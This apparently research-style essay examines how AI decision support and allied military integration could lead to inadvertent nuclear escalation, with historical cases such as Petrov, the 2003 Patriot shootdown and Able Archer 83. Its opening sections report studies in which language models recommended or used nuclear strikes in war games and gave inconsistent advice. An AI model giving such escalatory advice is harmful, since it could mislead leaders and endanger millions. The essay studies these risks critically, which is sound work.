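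GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended their use when advising on a single decision. Either the role or the format could explain this difference, since a model in a long game has time to fall behind and resort to extreme measures. Results from one kind of test are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in the other.

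The advice is also unstable, which is a more immediate problem for a headquarters. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Two allied headquarters could therefore ask the same model the same question, and only one might be advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons. More consistent advice is not necessarily more restrained, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

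The models' advice also depends on which state is asking. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Claude did so most often for France and Pakistan. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But the United States, Britain and France could describe the same crisis to the same model and get different recommendations, and each might look like an independent view. The language a model reasons in may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

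The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether experts would have threatened nuclear use more or less often than the models. It also leaves out options an alliance would want, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models picked it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. An officer who can only accept or reject a recommendation would never learn that the software could have produced a more cautious one.

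### Is a human in the loop enough?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The American promise also covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions, as Vox quotes it.

These promises would stop a program from launching weapons by itself, but they do much less to prevent decisions based on bad information. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, asked in his slides what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT (Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*). The president would still make the decision but have no other evidence to check the screens against.

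Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that current AI systems could trigger a war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his research on psychic numbing, people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A program that ranks options by score might well make this worse, because ten million deaths would appear as one figure in a column.

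If AI advice affects what the human in the loop notices and how much time they have to think, that person is not an independent safeguard. Experiments support part of this argument, showing that people do follow wrong advice they could have checked. In one study, cadets did so less than half as often as the public, so the tendency isn't fixed, but the study was not designed to show whether their training was the reason. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be on a president with minutes to decide.

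Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, also expect leaders to defer to chatbots because chatbots sound as though they have deliberated. A leader may therefore treat an output as a considered judgement and feel less responsible for the decision. Erskine and Miller believe that language models only imitate reasoning. Many AI researchers would disagree, but the argument doesn't depend on that belief, since a leader might defer even more readily to a model that does reason well.

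*Devil on the Shoulder*, a conference paper from June 2026, makes the stronger claim that AI decision support may systematically push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression. The results of Payne's games fit that claim better than the benchmark results do. On present evidence, the direction of the push seems to depend on the model and on how the question is asked.

Others argue that AI can help leaders understand escalation before they cause it. CSIS complains that writers on inadvertent escalation often ignore how better information can calm a crisis. Payne himself thinks simulations like his could be valuable, because models can play thousands of games and explore how an opponent might react, provided researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like people. In 1950, a program that repeatedly listed Chinese intervention in Korea as a possibility might at least have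 prompted American leaders to argue about it.

Payne's results also show where such a tool could fail. The models usually predicted each other's moves well, but they made some of their worst errors just before a deadline, when a previously restrained player suddenly escalated. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. A leader who relied on that forecast would have been misled, even though the analysis behind it was reasonable.

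A person would almost certainly give the order to launch nuclear weapons, but software might have made a false alarm look convincing to that person. Some sceptics see humans rather than AI as the danger, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests.

Relying on human review is harder to justify if AI outperforms the reviewers. Former American officials discuss this possibility in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, focusing on tasks where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. If software identifies missiles better than officers do, an officer who overrules it will probably be wrong. Human review is then most valuable when the officer knows something the software doesn't.

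### Petrov's doubt

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American Minuteman missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, repeats Orlando's view that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. That is a guess, since Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, and their ground radars would have detected nothing.

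Petrov's reasoning was good, but he was also lucky that the error was implausible. He expected a real attack to involve many more missiles than the system reported. That rule would not have exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which showed far larger attacks. A classifier that has learned what real attacks look like may make more plausible errors.

An officer in an alliance today would also have to judge how much weight to give allies' approval. Suppose five allied headquarters have approved the assessment that the four vehicles are preparing to fire. If each had reviewed the evidence carefully and independently, as the careful officer did, the chance that it was right would rise from 42% to more than 99.9%. If each had looked at the same red symbol for 30 seconds and would have approved 90% of wrong assessments, the chance would be at most about 49%. It would be even lower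 if the same misleading image fooled all five, which shared data and models make more likely.

Petrov had to doubt one new satellite system, whereas the allied officer would have to doubt five governments, probably including some with better satellites and more staff, and explain why within minutes. An objection might also delay the defences of countries that believed they were under threat, and few people would risk that on a hunch. During the false alarm of June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because different command posts had different numbers of incoming missiles, a clue that a shared display removes.

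The officer would find it easier to doubt the AI's advice if they could open the original photograph, see the 42% figure and find out who had checked the image. They might then learn that only one person in the alliance, or nobody, had looked at the picture of the four vehicles.

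## How linked targeting ties conventional operations to nuclear forces

Allies who believe that the four vehicles are about to fire could attack them instead of dispersing their own aircraft. They might only want to protect an airfield. But if the vehicles carry nuclear missiles, the attack would destroy part of the opponent's deterrent, and the opponent may conclude that the allies plan to destroy the rest.

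### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that conventional weapons increasingly threaten satellites, radars and communications that also serve nuclear forces. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear-armed missiles, according to a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. Now they also help defences intercept conventional missiles. An opponent in a conventional war therefore has a good reason to blind them, which would also cost the United States some of its nuclear warning.

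Acton describes three ways such an attack could escalate. In one, which he calls crisis instability, a state fears losing its ability to retaliate and takes precautions that look like preparations for a nuclear strike. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) suggests that if the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them quickly if its radars failed or detected an attack.

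Another risk is misinterpreted warning. China might attack American satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, and the United States might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

The last is what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. American plans for a nuclear war include destroying enemy weapons before they can be used, and finding mobile missiles requires many of the same satellites and communications. If those start to fail, leaders may feel they have to act before they lose the option. Acton doesn't think the United States could disarm Russia or China, as he stressed in a preface he added later, but he argues that leaders may cling to the option anyway.

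The earlier warning example shows why losing a sensor is so dangerous. Suppose an opponent is 4.5 times as likely to destroy a radar when preparing a nuclear attack as in an ordinary conventional war. The loss of the radar by itself would raise the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 22,000. If a satellite then gives a false alarm, the estimate rises to about 1 in 23, compared with about 1 in 10,000 if the radar were still working and had detected nothing. Most of that difference comes from having no radar to check the alarm against, and only a little from suspicion about why the radar was hit.

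Alliances spread these targets across more countries. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that Fylingdales, in England, was the only large American warning radar likely to be of much use in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. An opponent could want to destroy it for that reason alone, and doing so would damage both American and British warning of nuclear attack. Acton also expected that NATO's small presence in the Baltic states would push the United States to strike early and deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to buy time for reinforcements. More allied troops in the region would annoy Moscow but make those strikes less necessary.

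Not everyone accepts that entanglement is so dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked dual-capable systems, which can carry out nuclear or conventional missions, without starting a nuclear war. It adds that an attacker may leave such systems alone because hitting them is too risky. The war in Ukraine supports the first point. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, as SIPRI notes, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up those attacks, so Russia would have more to fear from the same strikes by an alliance with three nuclear powers.

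### AI outside nuclear command

In a June 2025 SIPRI analysis, Chernavskikh and Palayer apply this reasoning to AI. They distinguish AI in nuclear command systems, in the missiles and vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. They focus on the last because a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch doesn't cover it.

One concern is decision-support software, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. It can push leaders towards escalation even when it recommends nothing. For example, if a display groups six unrelated movements under one heading, leaders may assume they are connected.

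Another concern is autonomy in systems with counterforce potential, the ability to attack an opponent's military forces, including the nuclear weapons it would use to retaliate. AI can help find mobile launchers and submarines, guide weapons to them and keep drones working when an opponent jams their communications. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons this way may use them early. The state that owns the drones may also become more willing to attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

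SIPRI considers some nuclear states more exposed than others. Russia and the United States have large, varied arsenals, and SIPRI expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive in the near term. India, Pakistan and North Korea have smaller, less varied arsenals. China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about American conventional capabilities. If so, AI may already be contributing to that build-up, whether or not it could find China's missiles.

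The paper's argument is about mechanisms. It doesn't estimate how often any of them would operate, or examine what changes when the sensor, the software and the weapon belong to different countries.

### From one ally's sensor to another's weapon

Consider a shared targeting chain of the kind that a common platform such as Maven makes easier:

1. Ally A's drone photographs a mobile launcher, and its software labels the launcher "conventional".
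2. Ally A sends the position and the label to the common platform.
3. The platform ranks the launcher near the top of the target list because it could hit an allied airfield within the hour.
4. The platform proposes ally C's missile battery, the only one within range, and an officer from ally B approves.
5. Ally C's crew receives the coordinates and fires.

The risk of hitting a nuclear launcher arises at the first step, when software labels each launcher as conventional or nuclear. Suppose the opponent has 80 conventional and 20 nuclear launchers, and the software correctly labels 90% of each kind. It then labels 74 launchers "conventional", two of which are nuclear. A strike on any one of those 74 has less than a 3% chance of hitting a nuclear launcher, which an officer might reasonably accept in wartime.

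But the risk grows with the number of strikes. The allies have a 13% chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher if they attack five launchers from the list, and a 65% chance if they attack 30. A platform that lets allies strike six times as many targets can therefore make this accident five times as likely, even though the software is just as accurate and every officer has applied the same standard.

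Even a perfect image classifier could not tell whether some missiles carry nuclear warheads. China's DF-26 reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the launcher looks the same in both cases. If the software had no way to tell the opponent's launchers apart, ten strikes would have about a 90% chance of hitting at least one of the 20 nuclear ones. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) warns that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart before launch. Mistaking conventional missiles for nuclear ones is also dangerous. In an example Acton gives in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, China deploys conventional DF-26s, American intelligence takes them for nuclear ones, and Washington wrongly perceives a major escalation.

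Countries set conditions on how others may use their data and weapons. Labels let software enforce these conditions, but the labels can get lost along the chain. The cases in the table are hypothetical.

| National restriction | What the platform receives | How the restriction gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ally A shares a photograph but forbids its use in attacks | A position that software has extracted from the photograph | The tag stays with the photograph and nobody copies it to the position |
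| Ally A won't help attack a launcher that has more than a 1% chance of being nuclear | "Conventional" | The label leaves out the probability |
| Ally B keeps a secret list of suspected nuclear sites | Nothing | Ally C has no clearance to see the list, so the platform can't check targets against it |
| Ally C needs a minister's approval to fire into the opponent's home territory | "Battery available, target in range" | The status message has no field for political permission |

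The secret list is probably the hardest of these to fix. Information about where an opponent keeps its nuclear weapons would help an ally avoid them, but it is among the most closely guarded intelligence a state has. Ally B could let the platform reject a target without giving a reason, but ally C would learn a good deal about where the weapons are from a few rejections in the same valley.

### Planning with South Korea

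A strike on a nuclear launcher can be deliberate. South Korea's plans include a "Kill Chain", which aims to destroy North Korean missiles, including nuclear ones, before launch. Since 2024, Seoul and Washington have been connecting South Korean conventional forces more closely to American nuclear operations, a policy called conventional-nuclear integration.

The two presidents announced guidelines for this on 11 July 2024, in The White House's *Joint Statement by President Joseph R. Biden of the United States* (2024). A South Korean official, Kim Tae-hyo, said the guidelines meant that "US nuclear weapons are specifically being assigned to missions on the Korean Peninsula", according to AAP's *US, South Korea sign nuclear guideline strategy*. That September, US and South Korean officials practised nuclear consultation in a two-day tabletop simulation, and in October South Korea set up its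 own Strategic Command, which has no nuclear weapons. By November 2025 the allies had also held tabletop exercises on conventional-nuclear integration, which the defence ministers welcomed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique*. A month later South Korea promised to take the "leading role" in the peninsula's conventional defence, according to The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term* (2025). In June 2026 the allies signed security guidelines for their nuclear consultations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US and South Korea Hold Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting in Seoul*.

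In *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*, Sohn (2026) describes how South Korea would support American nuclear operations with surveillance, precision strikes and air defence. The model is a NATO arrangement in which allies' conventional aircraft support nuclear missions. Washington alone still decides which targets to hit with nuclear weapons, in what order and when.

Under this division of labour, South Korean officers could plan a conventional strike on a North Korean command post without knowing that American plans depend on leaving it intact, perhaps so that somebody in Pyongyang can still order a ceasefire. Closer planning would help prevent that, and could also make nuclear use less likely by giving both governments stronger conventional options. Yi's definition of the policy in *ROK-U.S. CNI and Extended Deterrence Credibility* (2025) includes reducing the likelihood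 that an adversary will use nuclear weapons.

The policy also ties conventional operations more closely to nuclear ones. Yi, a South Korean naval officer, cites a definition that treats the policy as a subset of entanglement. If South Korean aircraft attack its air defences, North Korea must consider whether they are clearing a path for an American nuclear bomber. The planned software that searches satellite images for launchers preparing to fire adds a more direct risk. A false report from it could set off a conventional attack on a small nuclear force, giving the state under attack an obvious reason to fire its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

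The extent of the integration is uncertain. Yi wrote in May 2025 that there was no clear way to combine the two countries' forces, since South Korea hosts no American nuclear weapons and has no aircraft to carry them. Without further measures, the two militaries would fight separately and share information, much as before. Exercises since then may have changed this, but public statements describe meetings and principles more than working connections.

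North Korea deployed launchers for nuclear-capable missiles along its southern border after the guidelines were announced in 2024, according to *North Korea, South Korea Strengthen Deterrence* (Davenport, 2024). The timing doesn't prove that the guidelines were the reason. Still, launchers close to the border are easier for South Korean forces to reach, and they shorten the warning time for both sides.

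### Submarines and AUKUS

Mobile launchers can hide in valleys and tunnels, but missile submarines have a whole ocean to hide in, so they are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force for an attacker to destroy. The AUKUS work on submarine detection could make these submarines somewhat easier to find.

The defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced in December 2023 that common algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft would process data from one another's sonobuoys. A sonobuoy is a floating device that an aircraft drops into the sea to listen for submarines. Operators have to pick out any faint hum of a submarine's machinery from the noise of ships, whales and waves. Good software lets them monitor more buoys and recognise weaker signals. The common algorithms also let an Australian crew use recordings from British or American buoys.

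The ministers presented the work as a general improvement in anti-submarine warfare. In a war, the allies' most urgent targets would be attack submarines, which threaten their ships. But an opponent may have no way to tell whether the allies are hunting its attack submarines, its missile submarines or both, as Acton and colleagues point out. They think uncrewed underwater vehicles could make this worse, because a navy may use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk.

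A government that fears for its missile submarines could keep them close to home, put its land-based missiles on higher alert, or give submarine captains more freedom to fire if they lose contact. All three may look prudent to the government, but the last two raise the chance of accidental nuclear use.

The main argument against this fear is that the sea is large. Once an aircraft loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in a growing circle. The table shows how many buoys it would take to cover that circle, ignoring overlap, if each can detect a quiet submarine 3 km away, and how many if better software extends that range to 6 km. These ranges are illustrative because the real ones are secret and vary with water conditions.

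| Time since last contact | Area to search | Buoys needed (3 km range) | Buoys needed (6 km range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9,700 km² | 340 | 86 |
| 24 hours | 155,000 km² | 5,500 | 1,400 |
| 72 hours | 1.4 million km² | 49,000 | 12,000 |

A P-8A carries a little over a hundred buoys. After a day without contact, the allies would need more than ten aircraft to search for a single submarine, even with software that doubled the buoys' listening range. After three days, the search is hopeless without another clue.

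The top row is more worrying for the submarine's owner. One aircraft could search the whole area if allies share contacts quickly enough to resume the search within six hours and the software really does double the range. Cutting the gap between contacts from 24 hours to six shrinks the search area by a factor of 16, while doubling the range gives a factor of four. Data sharing may therefore matter more than the AI. It matters most near straits and bases, where allied sensors have a good chance of making the first contact.

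Disarming an opponent is much harder than finding one of its submarines. If four are at sea and the allies have an independent 50% chance of tracking each, they have a 6% chance of tracking all four at once. A single Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so failing to track even one submarine could be catastrophic. However, if every submarine of a class had the same noisy pump and the allies' software had learned to recognise it, the chances would not be independent, and the allies would be more likely to track all four.

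AUKUS is unlikely to threaten a large submarine force in the open ocean soon, which fits SIPRI's general judgement about advanced states. It could be more worrying for a country whose few submarines must leave port through waters the allies watch. Because that country can't measure how well the allies' software works, it may prepare for a better system than the allies have.

### The Tornado and the Patriot, 2003

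The clearest evidence on how linked air defences misidentify targets comes from friendly fire between allies. At about 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer in an American Patriot air-defence battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

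The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found a combination of causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. They were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent met them.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them.
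- Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes that coalition aircraft used, so the battery could query the Tornado only in the other, encrypted mode.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered, had probably lost power without warning the crew.
- The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

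Loading the missing codes might not have saved the Tornado. If the transponder had lost all power, both identification modes would have failed together (a common-cause failure), so neither could have backed up the other.

Integration could have prevented the accident at several points. Air controllers knew that friendly aircraft were returning to Kuwait, and a crew with a proper data link might have recognized that the computer had classified a British aircraft as a missile. The automated classification was dangerous partly because the battery was cut off from the people who could correct it.

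The board recommended tighter classification criteria, changes to the Patriot's firing rules and training, and better warning to aircrews when a transponder fails. Procedures did not improve in time to stop another Patriot battery from mistaking an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile on 2 April and killing its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more reliable electronic identification, a better shared air picture and more operator control over the system.

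The Defense Science Board also explained why such accidents are hard to eliminate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and up to about 60 Patriot units could observe them, so batteries may have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. At one fatal error per million, several aircraft would be lost. Iraq fired few missiles by comparison, so a track that looked like a missile could easily be a friendly aircraft. Shared identification is therefore most valuable when friendly aircraft far outnumber threats, as they usually do for an alliance with a large air force. A correct reply removes an aircraft from the target list in seconds, and such successes go unreported.

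### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Allied identification failed again on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM announced the incident the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

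A Kuwaiti F/A-18 probably fired the missiles, according to unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot in that position should query the other aircraft electronically, then identify it by eye, and even then hold fire unless it shows hostile intent. Whether the F-15Es' transponders were on is unclear. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. But The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* called it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range.

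Investigators have not published a cause. The case shows that allies with American-made aircraft and shared procedures can still shoot each other down. It is poor evidence about AI, however, because no public information suggests that a classifier chose the targets. Kuwait said it had taken "joint technical measures" afterwards but gave no details.

Other recent cases involved only American forces, so differences between allies' networks, training and rules can't explain the errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). An unnamed official said that near misses were common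 at Hormuz because pilots had to fly close to drones and missiles, where it was "hard to tell what's what" (International Business Times UK, *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*, 2026).

The F-16 case also shows how an identification error could contribute to escalation. A day after the loss, American officials had not ruled out hostile fire, and CENTCOM announced its assessment only on the second day. Some F-15Es and F-16s can carry nuclear bombs. If one of these aircraft disappeared during a nuclear crisis, its government might have to decide how to respond before it knew that an ally, or one of its own pilots, had shot it down.

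## How an opponent reads an integrated alliance

An alliance can set off an accidental nuclear war without making a mistake itself. An opponent watching from outside has to guess what is happening, and it may guess wrongly even when the alliance's forces have done exactly what their governments wanted. Allies, by contrast, can call each other after a friendly-fire incident and work out what happened.

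Integration makes it harder for an opponent to guess the allies' intentions, partly because it makes the allies faster. Suppose the allies need seven days to prepare an attack, and the opponent's spies need four days to find out whether the preparations are real. The opponent then has three days to react. If better networks cut the allies' preparation to three days, an attack could come before the spies find out. The opponent therefore has to ready its own forces whenever the allies start moving, even for an exercise. The allies may have wanted the speed purely for defence, but it would be just as useful for a first strike.

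An opponent may also mistake one ally's action for an action by the whole alliance. Suppose that each of NATO's 32 members has an independent 1% chance each week of doing something that looks like preparation for war, such as dispersing aircraft. An opponent that treats the members as separate states will learn little about Washington's plans when one small country disperses its aircraft. If it assumes that all the members follow one plan, it will see what looks like the start of an alliance-wide mobilisation in about 28% of weeks. A shared command network makes that assumption more reasonable, because the orders could come from one place.

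### What NATO rehearsed in November 1983

Able Archer 83 is the best-known case of an opponent reacting to an alliance that was only practising. It was one of a series of annual command post exercises, in which headquarters staffs exchanged messages but moved few real forces. In the 1983 scenario, as the historian Simon Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and finally with an all-out attack on the Warsaw Pact's heartland.

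The real situation was also tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill.

A British report of March 1984, quoted in the *Editorial Note* on Able Archer 83 in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, lists what was new in the 1983 exercise. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to the units below them. In earlier years, the scenario began with forces already at General Alert. In 1983, messages sent beforehand raised them to it in stages from normal readiness, though only on paper. Anyone listening in would have heard something much closer to a real mobilisation.

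*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes other features that could have worried Moscow. During Autumn Forge, the larger series to which Able Archer belonged, 170 flights under radio silence carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and officers sometimes mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". Miles writes, however, that President Ronald Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of Able Archer so that Moscow would recognise it as a rehearsal.

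Sources disagree about when Able Archer began. The British report dates it to 2–11 November, but a US Air Force after-action report contradicts those dates, according to a letter to the journal *Survival* reproduced in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017). Miles and a later American review both give 7 to 11 November. If the later start date is right, Soviet forces went on alert five days before the exercise started.

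### The Soviet alert

The table draws on the review, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in 1990, and on a 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. The memorandum appears in a second *Editorial Note* in the same official American series.

| Date | What Soviet forces did | What American officers knew |
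|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert | Nothing yet |
| 4 November | Air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions | The National Security Agency (NSA) reported the alert that evening |
| 5 November | The alert continued | Perroots read the report and advised against raising the American alert |
| 8 or 9 November | Moscow cabled KGB stations in Western Europe to report on American bases | Nothing about the cables |
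| About 9 November | Armed fighters stood on air-defence alert at an East German base | Overhead photographs showed the fighters, and analysts raised a warning |
| 11 November | Normal training flights resumed | The exercise ended |
| 2 December | | The NSA reported that another air army's alert had included preparations for immediate nuclear use |

The divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron found its aircraft unexpectedly out of balance and asked to leave off their jamming pods. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading a real war load, with weapons it had never loaded before. The board's list of Soviet measures also includes helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and more than 36 intelligence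 flights, well above the number during earlier Able Archers.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their real forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but that the evidence did not justify raising it. If he had advised raising it, Soviet intelligence would have seen American crews loading real aircraft during what was supposed to be a rehearsal.

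American analysts took a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. The pause ran into a weekend and then into the 7 November holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution, when nobody expected training flights. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise to another date.

### RYaN, an early allied warning system

The Soviet Union had meanwhile been building its own system to detect a surprise attack. In May 1981, the KGB announced the system to its officers as RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Intelligence services across the Warsaw Pact were to watch for signs that the West was preparing to attack and report them to Moscow, where computers would help evaluate them.

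By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. East Germany's Stasi thought it could cover 226 of them. Some indicators were sensible, such as orders to deploy nuclear weapons. Miles mentions much weaker ones, including unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

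With so many indicators, some will always look alarming. If each has a 5% monthly chance of appearing for innocent reasons, about 15 will appear in an ordinary month. The KGB recognised this problem, and *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general's warning against being deceived by the number of Western measures. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time", as Miles notes.

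According to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they didn't believe them. Moscow became alarmed by the reports it had ordered and demanded more, which Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

Intelligence officers can mislead their superiors without lying. Suppose that ten officers each check whether a ministry's lights are on late at night, and that the chance of seeing lights is 60% before an attack and 30% otherwise. Three officers see lights and seven don't. The ten observations should cut the estimated odds of an attack to about a sixth of what they were. But if only the three who saw lights send a report, their superiors will raise their estimate of the odds eightfold. Computers would have processed the three reports faster but reached the same wrong answer.

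Moscow's allies could have corrected some of these errors by judging the evidence differently. At the 1984 meeting, the KGB and the Stasi discussed how to divide their coverage and where to overlap as a safeguard. But the Stasi also agreed to revise its list of indicators "in strict congruity" with the KGB's. Two services that look for the same signs are likely to make the same mistakes, as are two allied headquarters that use the same classifier.

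Jones and colleagues, drawing on the board's report, describe a Soviet computer model that weighted 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including indicators from agents abroad. It calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power by 1984. The figure can look precise even though the weights were guesses.

RYaN was not yet a working warning system in November 1983. Miles shows that a month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. The KGB did not create a dedicated division until July 1984, using 50 of the 300 posts it set aside for the project. KGB officers had been collecting indicators by hand since at least February 1983, so RYaN may have contributed to Soviet anxiety. But no evidence shows that a computer warned Soviet leaders about Able Archer.

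### Was there a war scare?

The advisory board believed the danger had been serious. After reviewing hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews it had conducted, it concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing either to pre-empt a NATO strike or to counterattack. It also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984 for too confidently dismissing Soviet fears as propaganda.

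One of the board's reasons was that the Warsaw Pact's own exercises always had NATO launching its surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre. Such a belief can make an exercise alarming even to a planner who thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose he puts the chance of a NATO attack at 1 in 1,000 a year. If it could come at any time, the chance in a given week is about 1 in 52,000. If he keeps the same annual estimate but is sure that NATO would attack only during the week of its autumn exercise, the chance in that week is 1 in 1,000.

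Miles thinks the war scare is a myth. Gordievsky, the main source for it, didn't know about the military alert. East German officers had a summary of the exercise scenario in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet General Staff listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's circuits for releasing nuclear weapons, and believed it would recognise a real order. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, spent its first meeting after the exercise on domestic business.

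Miles also points out that when Stanislav Petrov dismissed the satellite warning that September, the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Commanders who expected an American attack would probably have argued with him.

Some of Miles's evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of it comes from interviews with retired Soviet officials, who had reasons to deny having panicked, and the KGB's archives remain mostly closed. He argues that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, and that frightened commanders would hardly have ended it then. But the board says only that it had ended by 11 November. He also thinks the alert was partly meant to show NATO that Soviet forces were ready, which is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that Soviet commanders ordered many of the steps to be taken in secret.

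The board's best evidence concerns air force units and Miles's concerns national leaders, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crews in East Germany could well have been sitting next to armed aircraft without the Politburo discussing the exercise. On that reading, nobody in Moscow was about to start a war in November 1983. The risk was in what would have followed if American commanders had armed their aircraft too.

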